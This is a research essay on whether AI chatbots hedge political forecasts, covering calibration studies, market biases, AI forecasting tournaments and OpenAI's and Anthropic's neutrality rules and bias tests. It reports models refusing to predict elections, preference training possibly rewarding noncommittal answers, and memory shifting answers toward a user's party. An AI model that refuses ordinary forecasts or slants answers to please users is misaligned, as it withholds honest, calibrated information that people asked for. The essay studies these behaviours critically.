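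GPT-4.1's scores in Karkar and Chopra's test look unreliable. The model answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. With that accuracy, its Brier score could be at most 0.34 if every stated probability was on the same side of 50% as its yes-or-no answer. It would reach 0.34 only if it said 50% whenever it was right and was certain whenever it was wrong. The most likely explanation is that the model sometimes reported its confidence in a "no" answer and the researchers scored that number as the probability of "yes". An apparent calibration problem can therefore come from the answer format.

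A question's topic label is also a poor measure of how politically charged it is. Lu's politics category included a question about when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate, and neither party had an obvious reason to prefer one date. It also included questions about whether each candidate's net favourability would exceed −8, which supporters and opponents would clearly care about. If models hedged only on questions like the favourability ones, an average over the whole category would understate the hedging.

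### Human forecasts of politics are too cautious

The crowd may also be a poor benchmark for detecting political hedging, because people hedge on politics too. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket through the end of 2025. For each topic and time before a market closed, Le estimated the calibration slope by fitting

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the market price,

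where *b* is the slope and *a* is the intercept. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, provided that the intercept is small.

| Time before the market closed | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 24–48 hours | 1.52 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| A week to a month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| More than a month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

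On Kalshi, political prices were too cautious, meaning too close to 50%, at every horizon except one to three hours before closing, when the slope was 0.93. An event priced at 70% a week before closing had about an 83% chance of happening. Political prices were also too cautious on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for sports.

Le does not identify the cause. On Kalshi, prices in large political trades were even closer to 50% than those in small ones, although one might expect big traders to know more. That pattern was not robust on Polymarket.

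These results complicate the topic comparisons. Polymarket supplied 300 of the 914 questions in Halawi and colleagues' test set. If its political prices were already too cautious in 2023, a system that hedged just as much would have looked no worse than the crowd. A model that copies market prices will also appear to hedge on politics, even if its training never rewarded caution. And a model that learned to forecast from human writing could have learned the same caution before preference training began. Extra hedging on politics in a finished model would therefore be weak evidence that preference training caused it, unless an earlier version of the same model hedged less.

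The bias also affects how people should read a market price. Kalshi puts Trump's removal at 22%. Correcting that with the slope for political contracts more than a month from closing gives about 10%, which is closer to the sceptics' view. This adjustment is rough, since it ignores the intercept and the market has about two years to run. Still, a chatbot could accurately repeat the 22% and overstate the risk.

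### AI forecasts of threats to US democracy

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) includes highly politically charged forecasting questions. The group, which surveys political scientists and the public, runs a Metaculus tournament about events that could weaken US democracy, such as a president suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. In summer 2026 it compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts with those of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

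The table shows their forecasts for eight events in 2027–2028 that the crowd and the AI systems generally considered likely. Events of all eight kinds had already happened at least once in 2025–2026.

| Event in 2027–2028 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President pardons or commutes the sentences of at least 10 affiliates | 95% | 71% | 73% | 95% |
| White House directs agencies to target three or more prominent critics | 85% | 82% | 70% | 88% |
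| Government formally investigates at least five leading universities | 85% | 85% | 80% | 93% |
| Government seeks to revoke citizenship over conduct after naturalisation | 81% | 84% | 76% | 93% |
| Justice Department leaders override procedure to pursue an opponent of the president | 80% | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| Murders or attempted murders of two or more judges or legislators | 79% | 50% | 27% | 87% |
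| Justice Department leaders override procedure to protect the president or allies | 75% | 76% | 72% | 95% |
| Federal court holds part of the executive branch in contempt | 75% | 73% | 79% | 93% |
| **Average** | **82%** | **75%** | **69%** | **92%** |

Mantic and Preseen were less confident than the crowd on average, while FutureSearch was much more confident. If all language models shared a tendency to hedge, it would probably shift all three in the same direction, unless the companies had corrected for it to different degrees. Much of Mantic and Preseen's apparent caution comes from one question, about violence against judges and legislators. Without it, Preseen's average confidence rises to 75% and Mantic's to 78%, compared with 82% for the crowd.

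Choosing events that the crowd thought likely also makes other forecasters look as if they are hedging. Some of the crowd's high forecasts will be too high by chance, and an equally good forecaster who doesn't share those errors will tend to give lower numbers. Questions on which the crowd was less sure are therefore a useful comparison. The next table shows the other six questions for 2027–2028 on which the crowd and the median AI forecast differed by at least 20 points.

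| Event in 2027–2028 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's net worth reaches four times its level before taking office | 66% | 19% | 31% | 14% |
| Congress passes new limits on voting or registration | 51% | 43% | 26% | 27% |
| President or another official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| Agency awards a firm $100 million after it spends $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president | 30% | 50% | 49% | 86% |
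| Two or more losing candidates for governor or senator refuse to concede | 27% | 48% | 23% | 55% |
| Three or more competitive races for governor or senator have no debates | 20% | 46% | 26% | 49% |

On the first three questions, all three AI systems were further from 50% than the crowd was. Defiance of a court order is a highly charged subject, yet none of the systems gave it more than a 17% chance. Mantic and FutureSearch gave nearly even odds on whether several races would go without debates, a question in which neither party has an obvious stake. Political caution would produce the opposite result, but six questions chosen for disagreement can't establish a pattern.

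The AI systems also gave low probabilities, which the older GPT-4 system rarely did. With one exception, the median AI forecast was within six points of the crowd's for every 2027–2028 event that the crowd gave 15% or less. Strong hedging would have put the AI forecasts for these events well above the crowd's. Forecasts that the president would suspend habeas corpus ranged only from 4% to 11% across the crowd, the AI systems and political scientists, after Bright Line Watch adjusted the political scientists' forecasts for their record of excessive pessimism.

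Some of the boldest AI forecasts concerned events that had already happened. The crowd gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because both had found that Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, was running for Congress. Metaculus then resolved the question as yes. FutureSearch gave 92% on the question about a $100 million award, citing a government contract with the prison company GEO Group, and Metaculus accepted that too.

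Other near-certain answers depended on interpretations of the rules that Bright Line Watch did not consider sufficient to settle the question. For example, Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. Such cases show that these systems will give confident answers to political questions, but they provide little evidence about how well the systems forecast uncertain events.

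The comparison has other limits. Mantic made its forecasts on June 16 and the crowd on August 11, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), so the crowd had eight more weeks of news. The AI systems are specialised products, as Alexander notes, and their makers may have corrected hedging that an ordinary chatbot would show. The comparison also lacked a matching set of uncharged questions. Most importantly, no event from 2027–2028 has had time to occur, and most of the unresolved questions for 2025–2026 stay open until December 31, 2026. Until enough of them resolve, nobody can tell whether Mantic's 71% on presidential pardons was too cautious or FutureSearch's 95% was overconfident.

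### Refusing to predict an election

People who ask an ordinary chatbot about an election may get no forecast. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) provide the largest record of this in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*. They wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US presidential election, varied the wording to produce more than 12,000 prompts, and sent most of them to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12. Some questions were about who would win, the result in each state, or the vote shares among groups such as men and women.

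Many of the models refused to predict the outcome. In one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet apologised and said that it could not predict future results "with any certainty". Every forecast worth asking for is uncertain, so this is a poor reason to withhold a probability. Cen and colleagues presume that safety training caused the refusals, but they did not test this.

A lack of current information may have contributed to the refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no internet access in this part of the study, and one of its refusals included the statement that Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Uncertainty about who is running is a good reason to avoid predicting vote shares, though a model could still give a rough estimate based on the parties' past results.

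The refusals depended heavily on how the researchers asked. The same model would predict the results of an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted. On September 23 it forecast that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably. It therefore gave numbers for a charged question about the future that did not directly ask who would win.

Cen and colleagues used the exit-poll answers to look for forecasts that the models would not state. They asked each model how all voters would answer a poll question, and how Harris voters and Trump voters would. If a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters will give some answer, its numbers imply that Harris voters make up 60% of the total, because

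0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%.

These numbers are invented, and the real calculation also included Joe Biden, who left the race on July 21. When the researchers considered only Harris and Trump, GPT-4o's answers about policy issues tended to imply more Harris voters, while its answers about the candidates and how well the federal government was working tended to imply more Trump voters. Some answers fitted no possible mix of voters. For example, GPT-4o predicted that voters as a whole would be less likely than Harris, Trump or Biden voters to expect a better life for the next generation.

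These inconsistencies weaken the idea that the models had a confident forecast and refused to give it. If a model's other answers imply a Harris win on one question and a Trump win on the next, it may have no stable estimate to hedge. But the method is indirect, and models are imperfect at handling percentages for groups of voters, so the test doesn't show that a direct forecast would have been equally unstable.

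The 2024 election was also a poor test of hedging because it was close. According to Le, presidential contracts were trading near 62 cents on the evening of the election. A model's forecast of 50% would have been only 12 points below the market price, and no single result could have shown which number was better.

Some errors from that election were not hedging. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared nine models' predictions of Harris's favourability with polls. The polls put her at roughly 45% to 50%, but all nine models were too high on average, with a median prediction of about 60%. Hedging would have kept the predictions near 50%, so a bias in Harris's favour explains the error better. Giving models internet access did not consistently reduce the error.

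Cen and colleagues did not ask models to forecast events outside politics, so their data can't show whether the models avoided elections in particular or forecasting in general. Lu found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, although they forecast other political events. Lu attributes this to censorship in DeepSeek's official service. Developers or governments can impose rules that stop a model from answering questions on one subject, regardless of what raters would have preferred.

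Refusals can also distort accuracy scores. If researchers drop unanswered questions, a model that avoids the most contested topics is scored only on the rest, so its average for politics may be too high or too low. A fair comparison of two models requires scoring them on the questions both answered and counting refusals separately.

By 2026, chatbots would pick election winners if a user insisted. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to consult polls and betting markets and name one winner for the House and one for the Senate. All ten picked the Democrats for both, and the Democrats did win the Senate. When Wheeler had them answer without polls, six of the ten said Republicans would keep the Senate.

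This informal test can't measure hedging, because Wheeler forbade vague answers and asked for winners instead of probabilities. A model that put the Democrats' chances at 51% and one that put them at 95% would have given the same answer. The test does show that the chatbots didn't always avoid forecasting elections, and that what they had read strongly affected which party they named. As Wheeler points out, ten chatbots that consult the same few websites provide much less than ten independent opinions.

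### Voting advice and personalised answers

Chatbots can also be cautious about recommending a candidate. A Princeton study found that ChatGPT rarely did so explicitly, although McQue reported that chatbots were recommending candidates before the 2026 midterms. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and had them ask political questions through their own accounts between October 31 and November 3. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

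The difference could come from the chatbots or from the questions. The Princeton participants asked open questions, such as whom to vote for in Texas if they cared most about the cost of living. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a website that questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok daily, listed the candidates and asked which one best matched a stated priority. In its published example from Alaska, all four chatbots named the same candidate. Over 30 days, at least one chatbot disagreed with the others on 42% of identical questions. The same chatbot can therefore look reticent or opinionated, depending on whether a question offers a list to choose from.

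Such results are not forecasts. Voting Monitor reported that chatbots picked the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins about 49% of the time in questions about Alaska's race for governor, while betting markets gave him an 87.5% chance of winning. The 49% is the share of questions on which the chatbots considered him the best match for a voter's priorities. It would not need to rise even if his victory were certain, so the gap between the two numbers is not evidence of hedging.

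The Princeton researchers mainly studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their earlier conversations. Each participant asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which weren't told whether memory was on, then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so only differences larger than that variation count as an effect of memory.

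Turning memory on moved answers toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, a small effect from an analysis the researchers describe as preliminary. The shift could be much larger in individual cases. In one example from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy received a neutral answer, rated 0, with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer was rated −3, the most Democratic rating possible. But ChatGPT's answers vary, so a single pair of answers may exaggerate memory's effect.

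The study measured slant in prose, so it can't show whether ChatGPT gives Democrats and Republicans different probabilities for the same event. If ChatGPT does, a test from a blank account would miss the difference. Researchers could check by slightly changing the Princeton method so that participants ask for a given candidate's chance of winning, with memory on and off, and then comparing the numbers by party. Cen and colleagues found that adding "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican" to a prompt changed the text of GPT-4o's answers more than other details about the user did, which is some reason to run the test.

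### How to isolate the effect of preference training

A good test would compare one model just before and just after preference training, on both politically charged and uncharged questions. Researchers would give both versions the same prompts and the same news, ask for a probability, and calculate a calibration slope for each of the four combinations. The result of interest is

(charged after − charged before) − (uncharged after − uncharged before).

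This is a difference in differences. Subtracting the earlier slope removes hedging the model learned before preference training, perhaps from human writing about politics. Subtracting the change on uncharged questions removes any effect preference training has on forecasts in general. A positive result would mean that preference training increased hedging more on charged questions than on others.

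The slopes in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Questions | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically charged | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| Uncharged | 1.1 | 1.2 | +0.1 |

The difference in differences is 0.3. For a charged event with a true chance of 85%, the model would typically give 76% before preference training and 71% after it. For an uncharged event with the same chance, it would go from 83% to 81%. Someone who tested only the finished model would see slopes of 1.9 for charged events and 1.2 for uncharged ones, and might attribute the whole difference of 0.7 to preference training, although 0.4 of it was there before.

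Calibration slopes suit this test better than the Brier gaps in the topic tables because a lack of information alone does not raise the slope. A model with little information still has a slope of 1 if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Slopes still miss some kinds of evasion. If preference training made the model answer exactly 50% to every charged question, the slope would be undefined, so researchers should also report resolution and the share of forecasts at exactly 50%. They should count refusals separately and calculate slopes only from questions that both versions of the model answered.

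Researchers need a better measure of political charge than a topic label. They could ask Democrats and Republicans which outcome of each event they would prefer, and call a question charged if the two groups clearly disagreed. This test would exclude many questions about politics, such as the date of a debate, and might include some about economics or public health.

The same ratings would help distinguish hedging from a partisan lean. Suppose a model slightly overestimates the probability of outcomes that Democrats want and underestimates the probability of outcomes that Republicans want. In a balanced set of questions, these errors act like random noise, which lowers the calibration slope and could hide real hedging. Researchers can avoid this by rewording every charged question so that "yes" is the outcome Democrats would welcome. A consistent lean then appears mainly in the intercept,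 so the slope can measure hedging.

Researchers who use market prices to match charged and uncharged questions for difficulty should first correct the prices for each topic's past errors. By Le's estimates, a political contract priced at 70% between two days and a week before closing has a chance of about 83%, while a sports contract with the same price and timing has a chance of about 71%. Pairing them would match an easier political question with a harder sports one. Researchers should also match questions on how long they have left to run, because the errors change over time. Sports prices were nearly calibrated in the last two days, but more than a month ahead they were skewed toward 50% as much as political prices were.

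There may be enough resolved forecasting questions to test whether models hedge more on politically charged ones. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) assembled 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, including 6,163 on politics and governance and 1,960 on economics and business. Only some of the political questions would count as charged. A fair test would also be limited to questions that resolved after a model's training data ended, so an older model would have more usable questions than a new one.

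A rough calculation suggests how many questions the test needs. Suppose each set contains 1,000 independent questions, the log-odds of the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, and the true slopes are around 1.2. Each estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.09. If the errors in the four slopes were independent, the difference in differences would have a standard error of about 0.18, too large to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably. The actual standard error should be smaller, because both versions of the model would answer the same questions and part of the error should cancel out. But many political questions depend on the same event. Fifty contracts about one election night contain much less information than fifty unrelated ones, so researchers need to count events as well as questions.

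The experiment also requires access to both versions of a model. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have the earlier versions of those models, but outsiders could run the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They should start from the version trained on example conversations rather than the base model, because it can already answer questions in a consistent format. A positive result would show that preference training caused the extra hedging, but not whether this came from the raters' own tastes or from developers' instructions to be neutral. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on judgements from raters given different instructions.

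## What do political neutrality rules ask of a forecast?

The best-known neutrality rules for AI models do not require noncommittal forecasts. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all separate questions of fact from questions of value, and all want models to be truthful about facts that one side dislikes. But their rules give little guidance on forecasts, which concern facts that nobody can check yet. OpenAI's and Anthropic's neutrality tests don't measure whether an answer turns out to be right, so a model could probably answer 50% to every contested question and still score well.

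### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the default is an objective point of view, and what that means depends on the question. On a factual question, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance. When several views deserve space, the model should give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

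Forecasts fall on the factual side of this line. OpenAI's guidance on expressing uncertainty lists "predictions of future states" as a source of uncertainty. When the evidence favours one party, a model that follows the guidance should say so and say how unsure it is.

By default, though, it should do this in words. OpenAI tells models not to use percentages unless a user or developer explicitly requests them, and suggests phrases such as "I think" for a leading guess that could well be wrong. A model could therefore say "I think party X will win" whether it puts the chance at 60% or 85%. A user who asks "What are the odds?" has arguably requested a number, unlike one who asks "Will party X win?" This rule could make a chatbot's forecasts vague, but it covers every subject, so it cannot explain why a model would hedge more on politics than on sport.

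The same guidance ranks five possible results of asking a model a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how far apart the results are, and those gaps determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five results score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, a confident answer scores 4*p* − 2 points on average and a hedged one scores 2*p* − 1, so the model should sound confident even when *p* is 51%. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of −2, the model should sound confident only when *p* is above 75%.

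The ranking also suits forecasts badly because it treats each answer as right or wrong. If a model gives party X an 85% chance and X loses, a grader would presumably call that a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below no answer. Yet if a model is well calibrated, parties it gives an 85% chance should lose 15% of the time. Distinguishing bad luck from bad judgement requires a score averaged over many forecasts, such as the Brier score.

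A model could easily learn the wrong lesson about forecasting from two of OpenAI's worked examples. In one, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and OpenAI approves of the model replying that it is flipping an imaginary coin. That is a harmless way to avoid a question of opinion, but it would misreport the evidence on a forecasting question. In the other, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI approves of a reply that the model can't predict her response, and disapproves of a reassuring "I'm sure she'll forgive you". Declining to predict makes sense when the model knows nothing about the girlfriend, but much less sense for an election with dozens of polls.

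OpenAI has since revised the document more than once. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on August 18, 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, which may have included the advice against percentages.

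Objectivity remains the default. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, explains that users and developers can explicitly request a viewpoint, but that a model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like. This matters more now because, under the new version, models should also use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. A model may use its memory to give short answers to a user who prefers them, but not to raise its estimate of the Democrats' chances for a user who votes for them.

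In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one. Mowshowitz found them similar in substance but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An 85% forecast about a contested event is one such case, since the evidence is strong but the outcome is open. Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which preference training rewards when raters judge a forecast before the event.

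### Anthropic's constitution and the federal order

Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which directly shapes Claude's behaviour during training. The company treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should usually keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, much as a judge or civil servant would. This applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic rules out false balance and wants Claude's confidence to be calibrated.

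The demand for calibration favors a reading of the neutrality rules in which Claude reports an 85% election forecast, along with the remaining 15%. How the rules apply is not obvious, because the evidence can be quite clear about the probability while leaving the result open. A model might class the question as ambiguous because the result is uncertain, and become reticent. But if that uncertainty were enough to justify reticence, Claude would have to be reticent about almost every forecast, including tomorrow's weather.

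How Anthropic trains Claude on these principles matters as much as their wording. In its *Election safeguards update*, written before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic says it rewards Claude during training for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Equal rigour does not imply equal probabilities, because a model can examine the case for two outcomes with equal care and find stronger evidence for one.

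Anthropic has also rewarded a trait that is riskier for forecasts. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reported in November 2025 that Claude should try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Across a hundred races, a calibrated model could easily pass this test, because it would give high chances to favourites from both parties. But in reinforcement learning a judge typically scores one answer at a time. An 85% chance of a Democratic victory might look liberal to some judges, while a 50% chance would look neither liberal nor conservative. It is unknown whether this has ever changed one of Claude's forecasts.

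The US government's rule is narrower. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

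The order does not mention forecasts, but a forecast is a kind of analysis, so the truth-seeking principle should cover it. Because information about the future is always incomplete, a cautious vendor could misuse the clause on uncertainty to justify moving forecasts toward 50%. But an 85% forecast already acknowledges uncertainty, and moving it to 50% would not make it more honest. The neutrality principle forbids deliberate partisan judgements, so it does not rule out an estimate based on polls.

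A vendor may still worry about how officials will react to an unwelcome forecast. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. An official who dislikes a forecast can complain at once, while evidence that a forecast was too noncommittal takes years to collect. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to hedge that has nothing to do with raters, though nobody has shown that any vendor acts on it.

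### How OpenAI scores political bias

A rule affects a model mainly through the tests developers use to check and train it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the neutral prompt on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative one, the user says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. None of the ten example prompts OpenAI printed is a request for the probability of a future event.

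GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer for five kinds of bias and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to guide the grading scored above zero. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Using the same method on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias.

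That last figure is low partly because few people ask slanted political questions. It doesn't measure hedging, which is not one of the five kinds of bias. OpenAI also excluded answers that depend on web search, although good forecasts often need recent news.

### How Anthropic scores even-handedness

Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model two requests on the same contested topic from opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican health policies, and comparing the answers to see whether it engages with both equally well. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and includes essays, humour and analytical questions, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. It also measures how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing perspectives, using words such as "however" and "although" as a sign of acknowledgement.

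Fortune's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top models are small, and the grader was a Claude model. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

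To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as well. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between the two graders of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, this was because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but only observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down.

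So an empty but neutral-sounding answer can pass one capable grader and fail another. In those pairs, the empty answer to one side also made the pair unbalanced. If a model gave equally empty answers to both sides, a grader could fault them only for being unhelpful.

### Could a good forecast lose marks?

Neither test was designed for forecasts, but their criteria suggest how a grader might treat one. The last two columns below are inferences from those criteria, not test results, for a case where the evidence supports a probability of 85%.

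| Criterion | What costs marks | A calibrated 85% | A needless 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User invalidation (OpenAI) | Dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing on facts | Safe if it only disagrees on facts | Safe |
| User escalation (OpenAI) | Amplifying the user's stance | At risk if the user hopes for the event | Safe |
| Personal political expression (OpenAI) | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | At risk if the grader mistakes a forecast for a wish | Safe |
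| Asymmetric coverage (OpenAI) | Leaving out legitimate viewpoints | At risk if most of the reasons point one way | Safe |
| Political refusals (OpenAI) | Declining to engage without a valid reason | Safe | Probably safe, since it is an answer |
| Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Helping one side more than the other | At risk if the model adds a warning to only one answer | At risk only if the grader finds it unhelpful |
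| Opposing perspectives (Anthropic) | Ignoring counterarguments | Safe if it explains how the forecast could fail | Safe if it gives both sides' reasons |
| Refusals (Anthropic) | Declining to help | Safe | Probably safe |

A rule of even-handedness could lead graders to penalize accurate forecasts. Suppose party X has an 85% chance of winning the next election, and one user asks for a memo on how X will win while another asks for the same memo about party Y. An honest model might write both memos with equal care but warn the second user that Y will probably lose. A grader who looks for equal treatment could count that warning as bias, although it reflects the evidence. The two responses would look balanced if the model gave neither user a forecast or told both that the race was a toss-up.

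Paired questions can work well for catching a model that dishonestly gives different users incompatible forecasts. If X and Y are mutually exclusive, and a model tells one user that X has an 85% chance and another that Y has a 60% chance, the two forecasts can't both be right. But this check doesn't catch a model that hedges by giving each a 50% chance, because those probabilities add up correctly.

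Neither test compares an answer with what later happened. A grader would give an 85% forecast the same mark whether X won or lost, and would not learn that the same kind of candidate kept winning the races the model called toss-ups.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a newer test, which OpenAI uses to score its models' compliance with the Model Spec as a whole. Later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s. The test has a related limit, because a model can follow a rule to express uncertainty every time and still express the wrong amount.

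These gaps matter more when developers use such scores for training, and OpenAI says it built its bias evaluation both to test and to train models. As a hypothetical example, suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives forecasts of 85% a reward that is 0.05 lower, on average, than it gives forecasts of 50%. If a reference model says 85% in four answers out of five and 50% in the rest, and β is 0.1, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of the 85% answer by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The share of 85% answers then falls from 80% to 71%. OpenAI or Anthropic could measure the real gap in an afternoon by grading the same answers twice and changing only the forecast probability.

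### The argument that 50% is neutral

Someone might argue that a neutral model should say 50% on contested questions because any other forecast favours a political side. On this view, a forecast above 50% favours the side that would welcome the event, and a forecast below 50% favours the other side.

The second premise uses "favour" to mean both "consider likely to win" and "support". A bookmaker can make a team the favourite while supporting its opponents, and a forecast of 85% for party X favours X only in the first sense. The premise is more plausible if it is about the forecast's effects, because X's supporters may use the number in fundraising emails. But they would use a strong poll in the same way, and few people think that pollsters must therefore report every race as tied.

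The claim that 50% favours neither side doesn't hold in a race with three candidates, because giving each of them a 50% chance of winning makes the chances add up to 150%. A gambler who trusted these numbers would be willing to pay 50 cents per candidate for a ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The three tickets would cost $1.50 and only one could pay out, so the gambler would lose 50 cents whoever won.

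The obvious repair, giving each candidate a third, makes the forecast depend on how many candidates are running. If a fourth joins the race, everyone's probability falls to a quarter, even if hardly anyone has heard of the new candidate. The forecast also depends on the wording. "Will the Republican lose?" is a yes-or-no question, so the first rule gives 50%, while the repaired rule gives 67% because two of the three original outcomes are defeats. Neither rule gives a way to decide which description of the race is neutral.

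Answering 50% to related questions can imply an extreme political claim, even when each question has only two answers. The Senate can remove a president only after the House has impeached him. If a model puts both impeachment and removal at 50%, its forecasts imply that the Senate is certain to convict if the House impeaches. Kalshi's prices of 65% for impeachment and 22% for removal imply a roughly one-in-three chance of conviction after impeachment.

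A defender could fall back on a milder rule that moves contested forecasts only part of the way toward 50%. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the model halves the log-odds of each. Its forecasts would then be 67%, 30% and 19%, which add up to about 115%. The leader's forecast would be 13 points below the true chance, and the third-place candidate's would be almost four times the true chance.

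The errors also don't cancel out over many races. If 60 of 100 seats are safe for party A and 40 are safe for party B, and the favored party wins each seat 95% of the time, A should expect to win 59 seats. A model that gives every race a 50% chance implies that A will win 50, so its supposedly neutral forecasts understate A's total by nine seats. Such forecasts are fair to both parties overall only if the parties have equally good prospects.

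A commenter on the blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* similarly asks whether a model that scores in the exact middle of a political quiz is neutral or biased toward centrism. The commenter suggests looking at how the score came about, since a model can score in the middle by taking varied positions that average out or by always choosing the middle position. For forecasts, an average of 50% for Democrats could come from a well-informed model that gives them 85% in half the races and 15% in the others, or from one that gives them 50% in every race.

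### One method for both sides

Neutrality can instead mean treating both sides' evidence by the same method. In a two-party race, let *E* be the evidence and *E*′ the same evidence with the parties' names exchanged. If *f* is the model's forecast that party X wins, a neutral method satisfies

*f*(*E*′) = 1 − *f*(*E*).

A model that gives X an 85% chance because X leads by six points in good polls should give Y an 85% chance if Y has the same lead. People expect roughly this of a referee, who must apply the same rules to both teams but doesn't have to make the game end in a tie.

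The swap has to cover everything relevant to the forecast. For instance, the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so anyone swapping the parties' names must also swap which party holds the presidency. Some differences, such as how reliably each party's supporters answer pollsters, can be hard to swap. A model that allows for them isn't partisan as long as it would make the same allowance for the other party on equally good evidence.

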